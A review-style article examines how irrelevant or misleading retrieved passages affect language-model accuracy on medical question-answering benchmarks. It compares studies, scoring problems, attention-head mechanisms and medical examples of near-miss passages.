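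Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested a subset of their questions with up to 50 PubMed passages retrieved by BM25. For written answers, ROUGE-L changed by less than 0.2 points between 5 and 50 passages. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B did best with 5 passages, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more. Mistral-7B's score declined steadily after 3 passages and was 51.2% with both 25 and 50, which may mean that a length limit cut off the extra text.

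### One model with two very different baselines

Retrieval had opposite effects on Llama-3.1-8B's MedMCQA accuracy in the two studies. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 80.8% to between 73.7% and 75.9%, depending on the corpus, while Kim and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 52.8% to as much as 62.0%. The baselines differ by 28 points, which is much larger than either effect. The baselines also differ on MedQA, at 83.8% and 67.2%.

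Sampling error can't explain this difference. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used 1,000 MedMCQA questions and Kim and colleagues used 500, which leaves error margins of a few points. For MedQA, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the whole official test set, and their score is more than 12 points above the top of Kim and colleagues' confidence interval.

The difference between the prompts should favour Kim and colleagues. Their exam prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning step by step and then choose a single option, which usually improves accuracy. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' published template tells the model to act as a clinical assistant, states the question and leaves a space for the answer. It doesn't ask for a single option, and the model may write up to 300 tokens.

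Worked examples in the prompt are another possible explanation. The published template contains none, but in a side experiment Nourbakhsh and colleagues added solved questions to the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.9% with one example and 10.1% with ten. The second score is far below chance, which suggests that the scoring program could not recognize an answer in many of the replies. The scores in this study therefore seem to depend on the form of the replies as well as their medical content.

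The scoring is the most likely source of the high baselines, although this is a conjecture. The paper gives no rule for deciding which option a reply has chosen. A program that accepted any reply containing the correct option would credit long replies that discuss several options. If retrieved text shortened the replies, accuracy would then appear to fall even if the model's choices stayed the same. The code is public, so researchers can check this.

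Other results also make the baseline of 80.8% hard to believe. It would put an 8-billion-parameter model well ahead of GPT-4, which scored 69.9% on MedMCQA in MIRAGE, and ahead of GPT-4o, which scored between 75% and 78% with one to eight passages in the tests by Kim and colleagues. The 52.8% baseline is close to GPT-3.5's 55.3%. On MedQA, Llama-3.1-70B reached 91.7% with text from Yahoo Answers but only 81.1% with medical textbooks, a difference that is hard to explain by the content of the two sources. Until someone resolves these problems, the multiple-choice losses that Nourbakhsh and colleagues report are weaker evidence of harm than the declines that Kim and colleagues measured on MedQA.

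### Why retrieval helps on some questions and not others

Kim and colleagues suggest that a model with a strong baseline has little to gain from retrieval. This fits GPT-4o, which improved only on harder questions. But a strong baseline can explain only a lack of improvement, not a drop in accuracy. It also can't explain why retrieval affected GPT-4 differently on two MIRAGE datasets where its baselines were almost the same. GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% to 82.8% on MedQA but rose from 84.3% to 92.6% on BioASQ. Weak models don't always benefit either. Llama 2 scored only 47.8% on MedQA without retrieval and lost three points with it.

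The contents of the corpus explain more. Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the same questions, retrieving from one corpus at a time. The ranges below cover four retrievers and two ways of merging their rankings.

| Corpus | PubMedQA | BioASQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 74.3% | 65.0% |
| PubMed | 54.8–69.0% | 75.7–88.5% | 63.7–66.7% |
| StatPearls | 23.2–30.6% | 57.8–61.2% | 64.7–67.5% |

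With every retriever, PubMed raised accuracy on the research questions and StatPearls lowered it. StatPearls is a reputable source, but its articles are clinical overviews and are unlikely to report the result of the particular study a question asks about. The model and the questions stayed the same, so this is good evidence that retrieving from a corpus without the answer can make a model less accurate than using no retrieval. On MedQA, the choice between the two corpora made little difference.

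A retriever can also miss an answer that is in the corpus. MedQA questions average 177 tokens, most of them patient history, and MedMCQA questions average 26. Long questions are harder to search with, which may be why, with retrieval, MedMCQA scores rose for five of the six models in MIRAGE while MedQA scores fell for five. But the two exams also differ in style and difficulty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

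Nourbakhsh and colleagues instead blame the models for failing to use the evidence. They argue that retrieval quality can't be the main bottleneck, because expert and lay corpora gave similar results. That doesn't follow, because the results would also be similar if the retrievers rarely found the answer in any of the corpora. Kim and colleagues found that most retrieved passages were irrelevant even when they came from expert sources.

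Nourbakhsh and colleagues have better support for the claim in a smaller test on PubMedQA. Qwen2.5-72B did not improve with retrieval, even though another model had judged the retrieved text sufficient to answer every question. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on the same questions rose from 41% to 66% with BM25 retrieval, so the ability to use good evidence varies a great deal between models of similar size.

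## How much accuracy is lost when irrelevant passages are added?

In the most striking experiment, adding 20 unrelated documents to the prompt cut one model's accuracy from 66% to 26%. Other experiments that kept a useful passage in the prompt found much smaller losses, and in one of them irrelevant text made fewer than 1% of correct answers wrong. The 40-point drop may be due as much to how the test scored replies as to distraction, although it is believable that the unrelated documents lowered accuracy.

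### Twenty unrelated documents

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran this test on 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model had judged the PubMed text from all four retrievers sufficient. Their five models answered the questions without retrieved text, with the retrieved text alone (the "clean" condition), and with 20 unrelated documents mixed into it (the "noisy" condition). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns are averages over the four retrievers.

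| Model | No retrieval | Clean, BM25 | Noisy, BM25 | Clean, average | Noisy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 58 | 30 | 52 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 66 | 26 | 62 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 51 | 31 | 48 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 38 | 31 | 38 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35 | 25 | 36 | 25 |

Adding irrelevant passages to clean retrieved text lowered the score for all 20 pairings of five models with four retrievers, each time to below the model's score without retrieval. The two Llama models gained the most from clean text and lost the most when irrelevant passages were added, so all five models ended up with similar scores.

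The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 questions, it is 4.9 percentage points for a score of 41% and 4.4 points for a score of 26%, which gives each score a 95% margin of error of nine or ten points. Chance can't explain the 40-point fall of Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than four standard errors of the difference however much the correct answers in the two conditions overlap. The evidence for Qwen2.5-72B is much weaker. Its change from 38% to 35% with clean text is well within the margin of error, and its further fall to 25% is only about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. All 20 comparisons point the same way, which strengthens the evidence, but they aren't independent because they all use the same 100 questions.

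### What else could have lowered the scores

Random guessing among three answers would get about 33% right, and 17 of the 20 noisy scores are below that. One such score is only weak evidence that a model does worse than guessing, since a guesser would get 26 or fewer out of 100 about 7% of the time. The right answer is "yes" for about 55% of PubMedQA questions and "maybe" for only about 11%, so if the 100 selected questions have a similar mix, always answering "yes" would beat every noisy score and every no-retrieval baseline in the table.

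Models could score this low by answering "maybe" more often. A model given documents about other subjects might reasonably become less certain, and "maybe" is usually the wrong answer here. That would be a real effect of noise, but less alarming than a model concluding that a useless treatment works.

The scores would also fall if the scoring program could not find an answer in the reply. As with the exam questions, the published prompts don't tell the model to choose one of the options. Llama-3.1-8B's collapse with ten solved examples suggests that long prompts can make this problem worse. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report only accuracy for the noisy test, not how often each model answered "maybe" or gave no readable answer, so their results don't rule out either explanation.

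Some of the clean scores are also hard to believe. Qwen2.5-72B got only 35% on PubMedQA with text that the judge considered sufficient, while GPT-3.5, an earlier and weaker model, got up to 69% with text from PubMed in the MIRAGE study. Either the judge approved text that didn't answer the question, the scoring missed correct replies, or Qwen2.5-72B is very poor at using evidence. Nourbakhsh and colleagues don't report comparing the judge with human experts.

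The test also does not separate irrelevance from length. The study normally used five retrieved passages, so adding 20 would make the evidence about five times as long. Length alone is unlikely to explain the loss for Llama-3.1-70B, which did best on exam questions with 25 or more retrieved passages. A fairer test would compare adding 20 unrelated documents with adding 20 passages on the right subject, and would require the model to choose one of the three answers.

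### When a good passage stays in the prompt

An earlier benchmark used nearly the same mixture of good and bad text, with much better results. In *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B sets of documents in which 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% came from a search on the question's topics and the rest were irrelevant. The questions came from MedQA, medical MMLU, PubMedQA and BioASQ, with "insufficient information" added as an answer option.

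When all the documents were irrelevant, the models mostly chose "insufficient information". Accuracy rose sharply on all four question sets once 20% of the documents came from the search. This first step produced most of the improvement, and each further increase brought a smaller gain. The noisy test probably used the same proportion, with five retrieved passages among 25 documents, but Llama-3.1-70B did worse there than with no retrieval.

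The instructions may account for part of the difference. Ngo and colleagues warned the models that some documents might be irrelevant, and told them to identify the relevant ones and then reason step by step. The jump in performance from 0 to 20% relevant documents also exaggerates the value of those documents, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit even if it knows the answer. The team treated whatever the search returned for a question as relevant. Medical retrievers return a lot of irrelevant text, so the true share of useful documents was probably lower than labeled, which makes the models' performance at 20% more impressive.

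*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of a good passage more directly, using general-knowledge questions. Its distracting passages are true but concern a different year, place or person from the one in the question. The passage about the trial of corbetine in children is of this kind. Each of the 959 questions has four possible answers and an option to abstain, and the distracting passage always points to one of the wrong answers.

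Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On questions the models answered correctly without any passage, adding only the distracting passage made them switch to the wrong answer it suggested 29.3% of the time. This rate was only 0.9% when the prompt also contained a passage with the right answer, though false passages remained harmful even then. The models were restricted to a single option letter, so unreadable replies can't have affected the result.

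The conditions were easier than in medicine, because each prompt contained only one distracting claim and the good passage explicitly stated the answer for exactly the right year, place or person. A PubMed abstract about a slightly different group of patients is harder to apply. But the gap between 29.3% and 0.9% suggests that irrelevant text is most harmful when nothing in the prompt answers the question. That was the case for 31% of questions in the expert study by Kim and colleagues.

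### A distracting sentence inside the question

The most extensive medical evidence on distraction comes from MedDistractQA, a benchmark that does not use a retriever. To build it, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question, leaving the correct answer unchanged. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, each using a medical term from one of the wrong options. Some use the term figuratively, as when a patient with a urinary infection jokes that the plot of a novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. Others apply it to someone other than the patient, such as a friend of the patient's aunt who carries candy because of low blood sugar.

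Across 29 models, adding the figurative sentences lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points, and adding the bystanders lowered it by 1.3 to 17.9 points. The average loss depended heavily on the type of model.

| Type of model | Figurative sentence | Bystander sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Open, general (18 models) | −10.9 | −10.6 |
| Open, medical (3 models) | −10.0 | −9.0 |
| Proprietary (8 models) | −3.8 | −3.7 |

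These losses are good evidence that irrelevant text can change answers, because a single short sentence hardly lengthens the prompt. But they don't measure the effect of retrieved text. A retrieved passage appears under its own heading, and the prompt can include a warning that it may not apply. A sentence inside the case looks like part of the patient's history, and exam writers rarely include a detail for no reason. GPT-4o, for example, called the DNA joke in the urinary infection question a "hint" and chose the answer it pointed to. The added sentences also point to wrong options, whereas most irrelevant passages, such as the one about hip replacements, point to no option. MedDistractQA is therefore more like a test with clinical notes that contain irrelevant details than a test with irrelevant search results.

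In a separate test, Vishwanath and colleagues used MedCPT to retrieve one paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, and added it to the prompt. Most models became less accurate, with changes ranging from −10.3 to +1.9 points. Models that lost more accuracy from the textbook paragraph also tended to lose more from the distracting sentences, but one loss explained only 17 or 18% of the variation in the other.

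The team describes the textbook paragraphs as relevant and of high quality but does not report checking whether they helped with the questions. Kim and colleagues found that the first passage MedCPT returned was irrelevant for 82% of exam questions. If the rate was similar with the textbook, the experiment mostly tested irrelevant passages from a good source. Consistent with this, giving six of the models lower-ranked paragraphs instead made no significant difference to accuracy.

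*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, October 2026) repeated MedDistractQA on nine open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model lost between 7 and 13 points of accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of sentence. For the seven models that answered without reasoning first, the researchers read the choice from the probabilities of the option letters, so those losses don't depend on how a program interprets written replies.

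The team also built a harder version. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote up to eight sentences for each wrong option and kind of distraction. It then answered the question with each sentence added, and the team kept the one that pushed it furthest towards a wrong answer. With these sentences, the nine models lost about 20 to 30 points of accuracy. Answers that matched the option a sentence had targeted became 2.4 to 3.6 times as common, so the models were following the sentences and not just making more random mistakes. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the questions and agreed that none of the added sentences changed the right answer. Search engines don't select passages to mislead models, so ordinary retrieval noise should do less harm per sentence.

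### Which references the models cite

In *CRAB*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured whether models leave irrelevant retrieved references out of their answers. They collected 400 open-ended questions from biomedical experts, 100 each in English, French, German and Chinese. They then searched PubMed and Google, and experts sorted the results by whether they could answer the question. When the irrelevant references were too few or too easy to spot, the team searched with a slightly altered question. For a question on how the flu drug oseltamivir works, for example, they searched for the conditions it treats.

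In the main test, a prompt normally contained two relevant and three irrelevant references in random order. A model was correct when it cited a relevant reference or left an irrelevant one uncited. The overall score is the average of two F1 scores, one for relevant references and one for irrelevant ones. A perfect model would score 100, and one that tossed a coin for each reference would score about 49. The table gives some of the English results, with citation rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

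| Model | Relevant references cited | Irrelevant references cited | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 19% | 71.9 |
| o3-mini | 81% | 34% | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 32% | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 45% | 67.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 46% | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 38% | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 64% | 55.9 |

Every model in the table cited relevant references more often than irrelevant ones, but none was very selective. GPT-5 cited on average 1.4 of the three irrelevant references in each prompt, and GPT-4o cited about one. Some of the mistakes occurred because the irrelevant reference was on the same subject as the question. Asked who is most likely to catch salmonella and become severely ill, one model cited a page on how people catch it from contaminated food, and answered that people who handle such food are at greater risk.

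Citations appear to be a fair record of which references the models used. Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score changed only from 71.9 to 72.0 after experts checked whether the text before each of its English citations drew on the cited reference. Writing an answer seems to make it harder for models to select relevant references. When Zhong and colleagues asked ten models only to label each reference as relevant or irrelevant, the average score was 71.5, compared with 65.3 when the models had to write an answer with citations.

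CRAB can't be used to measure how much accuracy models lose when irrelevant references are added, because its questions have no standard answers and the models never answered them without noise. An irrelevant citation may only add a true but useless sentence to an otherwise good reply. Scores also differ between languages, with GPT-4o reaching 80.5 in Chinese. The main results table repeats the German scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the French columns, but the detailed tables give different French scores, so comparisons across languages need some care.

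### Ordinary search results

The most reassuring evidence comes from outside medicine. Cao and colleagues gave 11 models 1,500 general-knowledge questions, along with whatever two ordinary retrievers found in Wikipedia. They varied the number of passages from 5 to 100 and presented them in the retriever's order, in reverse and at random. Besides the no-degradation rate (how often retrieval leaves the result no worse), they computed two scores from the results for individual questions:

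- **Size robustness:** how often it does at least as well with a larger set of passages as with every smaller set.
- **Order robustness:** 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the result across the three orders. A question that the model gets right in every order, or wrong in every order, scores 1. A question that it gets right in only one or two of the three scores about 0.06.

All 11 models scored above 80% on each measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For order robustness, a score of 80% means the order of the passages changed the outcome in no more than about a fifth of cases. Accuracy generally rose as the number of passages increased, even though the later passages were presumably less relevant. Cao and colleagues conclude that models handle real search results better than earlier experiments with artificial noise suggested.

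Part of the contrast with the noisy medical test comes from the use of different measures. Llama-3.1-70B answered 41 of the 100 PubMedQA questions correctly without retrieval and 26 with noisy BM25 text. It therefore lost between 15 and 41 of its correct answers, which puts its no-degradation rate between 59% and 85%. Despite the large drop in accuracy, that rate could have been above 80%.

Mistral Large did worse with retrieval than without it on about 14% of questions, and its overall accuracy fell below its no-retrieval baseline. If it had kept every answer it got right without retrieval, its accuracy with retrieval would have been 12 points higher. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly without retrieval would lose one in five of those correct answers if retrieval made it wrong on an additional 14% of all questions.

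The general study also used easier material. Its questions ask about general facts, which Wikipedia covers well, and Cao and colleagues confirmed that the retrieved passages often contained the exact answer. Medical exam questions are harder to search for, and a passage rarely states the answer in the same words. The general study therefore shows what a model can do when the search usually works, but it is weaker evidence about questions for which the search returns nothing useful.

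### Do larger and newer models resist irrelevant text better?

A model that scores higher on the original questions usually loses less accuracy when a distracting sentence is added. In MedDistractQA, accuracy on the original questions explained 58% of the variation in how much accuracy models lost to figurative sentences, and 49% for bystander sentences. Medical training made no significant difference overall. Among three related models with 8 billion parameters, the medical model Meerkat was more resistant to distraction than the general Llama model it was built on, but the medical model UltraMedical was not.

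Model size alone has much less effect on how well a model handles retrieved text. In CRAB, Llama-3.1-70B outscored Llama-3.1-8B in all four languages, and Qwen2.5-72B outscored Qwen2.5-7B, but the differences were only 0.1 to 5.8 points. In the noisy PubMedQA test, Llama-3.1-70B led Llama-3.1-8B by ten points with clean text but by only two with noisy text. Cao and colleagues found that larger models often had a lower no-degradation rate, because a model that knows more answers has more correct answers that retrieved text can turn into wrong ones.

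The evidence on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, is mixed. Hong and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by testing Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning reduced its accuracy loss from 13.1 points to 7.5 on MedDistractQA, and from 29.7 to 20.5 on the harder version. Vishwanath and colleagues likewise found that two proprietary reasoning models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were among the most resistant to distraction. But smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of larger ones started with lower accuracy and tended to lose more to distraction.

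In CRAB, by contrast, reasoning models were often worse at selecting references. DeepSeek-R1 scored below DeepSeek-V3 in all four languages, and QwQ scored below Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was built on, in three of the four. In one example, the question was how COVID-19 affects pregnant women and their babies, and one reference covered heart-related microRNAs and the severity of COVID-19. DeepSeek-R1 cited this reference, reasoning that the findings might apply to pregnant women even though the reference did not mention pregnancy. Zhong and colleagues attribute the worse selection to training that concentrates on mathematics and code, but o3-mini is also a reasoning model and had one of the best scores.

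The two sets of results can both be right, because they measure different things. Extra reasoning may help a model choose the correct option but also give it more chances to use a marginal reference. The same distinction may explain why GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o in English, German and Chinese. In English, it cited more of both the relevant and the irrelevant references, but CRAB doesn't show whether its answers were less accurate.

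As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have added irrelevant medical passages to the prompts of the latest frontier models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help build and check their questions, but tested only open models. The closest medical study is *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 and other models on unusual clinical cases that guidelines don't cover. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini performed best at all three prompt sizes, with accuracy of up to about 82%. With five retrieved case reports, GPT-5.2 did better than specialized medical models that had received the correct report. This is encouraging because a search for rare cases is likely to return some reports that don't apply. But the study used ordinary retrieval and didn't deliberately add irrelevant reports, so it doesn't measure how much they reduce accuracy.

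## Why does irrelevant text change an answer?

Irrelevant text makes the words it contains more likely to appear in the answer and weakens the influence of the question. It does the most harm when it contains something that could pass for an answer. Very long prompts can also lower accuracy, even if the added text is blank. Most of the evidence comes from arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, so applying it to medicine usually requires inference. The main exception is an experiment that undid much of the damage from irrelevant PubMed abstracts by blocking a few components inside the models.

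### The first demonstrations

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems. A problem about the price of apples might include a sentence about the shopkeeper's age. The models' accuracy fell sharply. Later that year, *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, by Yoran and colleagues, showed that irrelevant retrieved passages could also cause wrong answers.

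In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu and colleagues tested random documents separately from passages that were on the question's topic but lacked the answer. The on-topic passages lowered accuracy, while the random documents did no harm and sometimes helped. This is hard to reconcile with the noisy PubMedQA test by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, in which 20 unrelated documents lowered every model's score.

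Later work suggests that an average can make random text look more harmless than it is. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random-letter words before questions from four general benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4, both with reasoning switched off.

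Individual questions changed much more. If Δᵢ is the change in how often a model gets question i right, the average of Δᵢ is the change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also averaged |Δᵢ|, which ignores the direction of the change. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the first average was −2.1 points and the second was 4.6. The worst-affected tenth of the questions lost an average of 26 points. (The last two figures are corrected for chance variation between runs.)

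Random text sometimes helped, and one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained 8.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. But the affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was zero. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its answers would change, but not whether they would improve or worsen. A developer therefore can't count on random text to help, even if it did in an earlier test.

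### Words in the prompt become more likely

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a model becomes more likely to produce a word simply because the word appears in the prompt. They call this effect contextual entrainment. They gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models simple factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, and put a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word before each question.

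The random word isolates the effect best, because its meaning can't explain the result. Putting "Promotion" before the mango question made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such a word usually has a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 to begin with, and putting it in the prompt could multiply that by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

A distracting word can become more likely without becoming the answer. Models give each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and each point of lead multiplies a word's odds over another by about 2.7. When Niu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for capital cities, the right capital led the distracting one by 10.8 points on average. Adding a distracting statement about another country cut this lead to 7.7, which raised the odds of the wrong capital about 21-fold, but the right one still came first. Entrainment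 should therefore matter most when the right answer has only a small lead, as it probably does on many difficult medical questions.

The team traced the effect to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. When they switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads, the distracting capital's average rank fell from about 38th to 1,290th, close to its rank without the distracting statement. Each type of fact seemed to need a different set of heads. Zheng and Shi (2026) revised that conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* after testing 19 types of fact in the same model. One set of heads, found using a mixture of types, reduced entrainment about as well as sets tailored to each type. This makes it more plausible that the same heads are active when a model handles medical facts, but neither team tested that.

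In the expert study, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, GPT-4o answered 400 mg to the question about Advil. Entrainment may have contributed, but so could ordinary misreading, since a standard dose that recurs in several studies looks like evidence.

### The question loses influence

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked at the right answer separately and found that irrelevant text lowers its logit too. The table shows one of their examples, the change in the logit of "Berlin" when different text comes before "The capital of Germany is".

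| Added text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

When the logit of "Berlin" falls by 2.3 points, its odds relative to a word whose logit stays the same fall to a tenth of what they were. The longer sentence about computers weakened the right answer almost as much as the false statement did, although the false statement presumably also made "Munich" more likely. The fact about France helped, even though it doesn't contain the answer, perhaps because it showed that the sentence should end with a city.

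Each attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the earlier words, so attention to irrelevant words leaves less for the question. Kukreja and colleagues identified the heads where a shift in attention from the question to the irrelevant text coincided with weaker support for the right answer. They then split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else. The part from the irrelevant text promoted words from that text but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The right answer lost support mainly because the question's words contributed less. The loss was much smaller when they compared irrelevant text with neutral filler, so much of it may come from adding any text at all.

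None of the 20 heads most strongly linked to the loss of support were in the set behind entrainment, so irrelevant text seems to promote wrong words and weaken the right one through partly separate mechanisms.

To test whether the heads matter in realistic tasks, the team used simple facts to pick about ten per model, then blocked those heads' access to the added context on four other tasks. One task was PubMedQA, with the supporting abstract in the prompt and irrelevant abstracts after it. Blocking the heads recovered 63% of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant abstracts. This is good evidence that a mechanism found with facts about capitals also operates on biomedical text.

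Irrelevant text may have a weaker effect on the models that medical systems normally use, which are trained to follow instructions. The four models in this test, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had no such training. Niu and colleagues included one model that did, and it was the only one in which irrelevant text did not lower the logit of the right answer.

### Near misses do more harm than random text

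Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the division into random and distracting passages with a continuous score. They gave a model a question q and an irrelevant passage p, and told it to answer from the passage or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

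A score of 0.9 means the model has a 90% chance of answering when it should have declined. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is wrong, so a model that answers correctly from memory despite the instruction also gets a high score. For this reason, Amiraz and colleagues use it only to compare passages for the same question.

They then tested whether passages with high scores reduce accuracy more. Each prompt contained a passage with the right answer, either alone or with one irrelevant passage, called a distractor. Weak distractors scored below 0.2 and hard ones scored above 0.8. For four of the seven models, the table gives the accuracy on general-knowledge questions with only the answer passage, and the percentage points lost when a distractor was added.

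| Model | Accuracy with the good passage only | Loss from a weak distractor | Loss from a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors lowered scores by about 6 to 11 points across all seven models, while weak ones lowered them by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Both kinds of prompt contained two passages, so the number of passages can't explain the difference.

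Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a second ranking step made the top ones even more distracting. A better retriever may therefore return fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones that remain are more likely to cause errors.

However, a passage needs more than the right topic to be distracting. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of irrelevant passage. Those that only discussed a related topic distracted least, and those that offered a wrong answer in uncertain terms distracted most. In one example, Falcon-3-3B was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". One passage linked the song to the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the other said that it was a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Entrainment may have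 contributed, since even a denial puts the wrong title in the prompt.

Some of these written passages present a wrong answer, which makes them closer to misleading than irrelevant. This may help explain why hard distractors did so much damage next to a good passage, while in MisleadQA a true statement about a different case almost never changed a correct answer when the prompt also contained the right one.

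The same passages tended to distract the seven models, but the effects of random letters had nothing in common between models. A plausible explanation is that a nearly relevant passage can cause a mistake that most readers could make, while meaningless text disrupts each model's calculations differently.

The sentences in the harder version of MedDistractQA also drew models towards particular wrong options, but they were part of the patient's case, not a retrieved passage.

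### Length and position

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from that of distraction. They took short problems and put filler between the question and the information needed to answer it. With about 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the original text exactly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

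The filler in that test was essays, which could have distracted the model, so the team replaced it with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. In the strictest version, they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, which left only the distance between the two parts. With 7,500 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by 15.9 points, from 62.8% to 46.9%. The 32 snippets in Xiong and colleagues' prompts are together about that long.

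Medical RAG prompts normally keep the question in one piece, unlike prompts that insert spaces in the middle of the problem. When Du and colleagues put up to 30,000 spaces before the whole problem instead, Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20%. Larger models did better. With spaces in the middle, GPT-4o lost at most about 2 points on MMLU, although it lost 7 to 8.5 on arithmetic. Adding 10,000 tokens of random letters changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy only slightly, which suggests that length alone now has little effect on the best models' accuracy.

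Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main influence on medical exam accuracy, even for Llama-3.1-8B. In the expert study's separate exam tests, the model's accuracy didn't decline steadily as passages were added. Useful passages may have made up for the longer prompt.

The position of the evidence can also matter. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models have most trouble using evidence near the middle of a long prompt. Du and colleagues put the evidence at the beginning or the end, so poor placement can't explain the losses they found. The effect looks modest with ordinary search results, since order changed the outcome for at most about a fifth of the general-knowledge questions that Cao and colleagues tested. There is little direct evidence for medicine. Zhong and colleagues shuffled the references in CRAB, which prevents position from favouring relevant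 or irrelevant ones but doesn't measure the effect of position.

### Instructions to use the text

A RAG prompt usually includes an instruction to base the answer on the supplied documents, which implies that they are worth using. When Shi and colleagues instead told models to ignore irrelevant information in the arithmetic problems, accuracy improved. The models could evidently disregard some of the irrelevant text but didn't always do so without being asked.

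The medical evidence is only suggestive. A warning about irrelevant documents may partly explain why models did better in the test by Ngo and colleagues than in the noisy PubMedQA test, but the two studies also differed in their models, answer options and scoring. A direct test would compare one medical model's answers when given the same passages with and without the warning.

### Why medicine has so many close but wrong passages

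Different diseases can share most of their symptoms, and doctors often write about them together to tell them apart. A search based on the symptoms will therefore find articles on the wrong disease. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who has never menstruated and has no uterus, but has normal breast development and XX chromosomes. The correct diagnosis is Müllerian agenesis, a condition in which the uterus doesn't develop. Androgen insensitivity syndrome looks nearly the same from the outside, but it affects people with XY chromosomes and typically involves higher testosterone.

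Articles about both conditions contain phrases such as "primary amenorrhea" (never having menstruated) and "absent uterus", so a search for one easily returns articles about the other. Even an entirely accurate article on androgen insensitivity is a poor source for this patient, and it would add the name of a plausible but wrong diagnosis to the prompt.

Passages about drugs cause similar confusion. Another question in *Ruling Out to Rule In* describes a 65-year-old man with typical signs of Parkinson's disease who improves on an antiviral drug. The answer is amantadine, an antiviral that doctors also use for Parkinson's. The system searched with a model-written description of the disease, and two of the top three passages were about drugs that had caused Parkinson-like symptoms rather than treated them. The model chose ribavirin, another antiviral.

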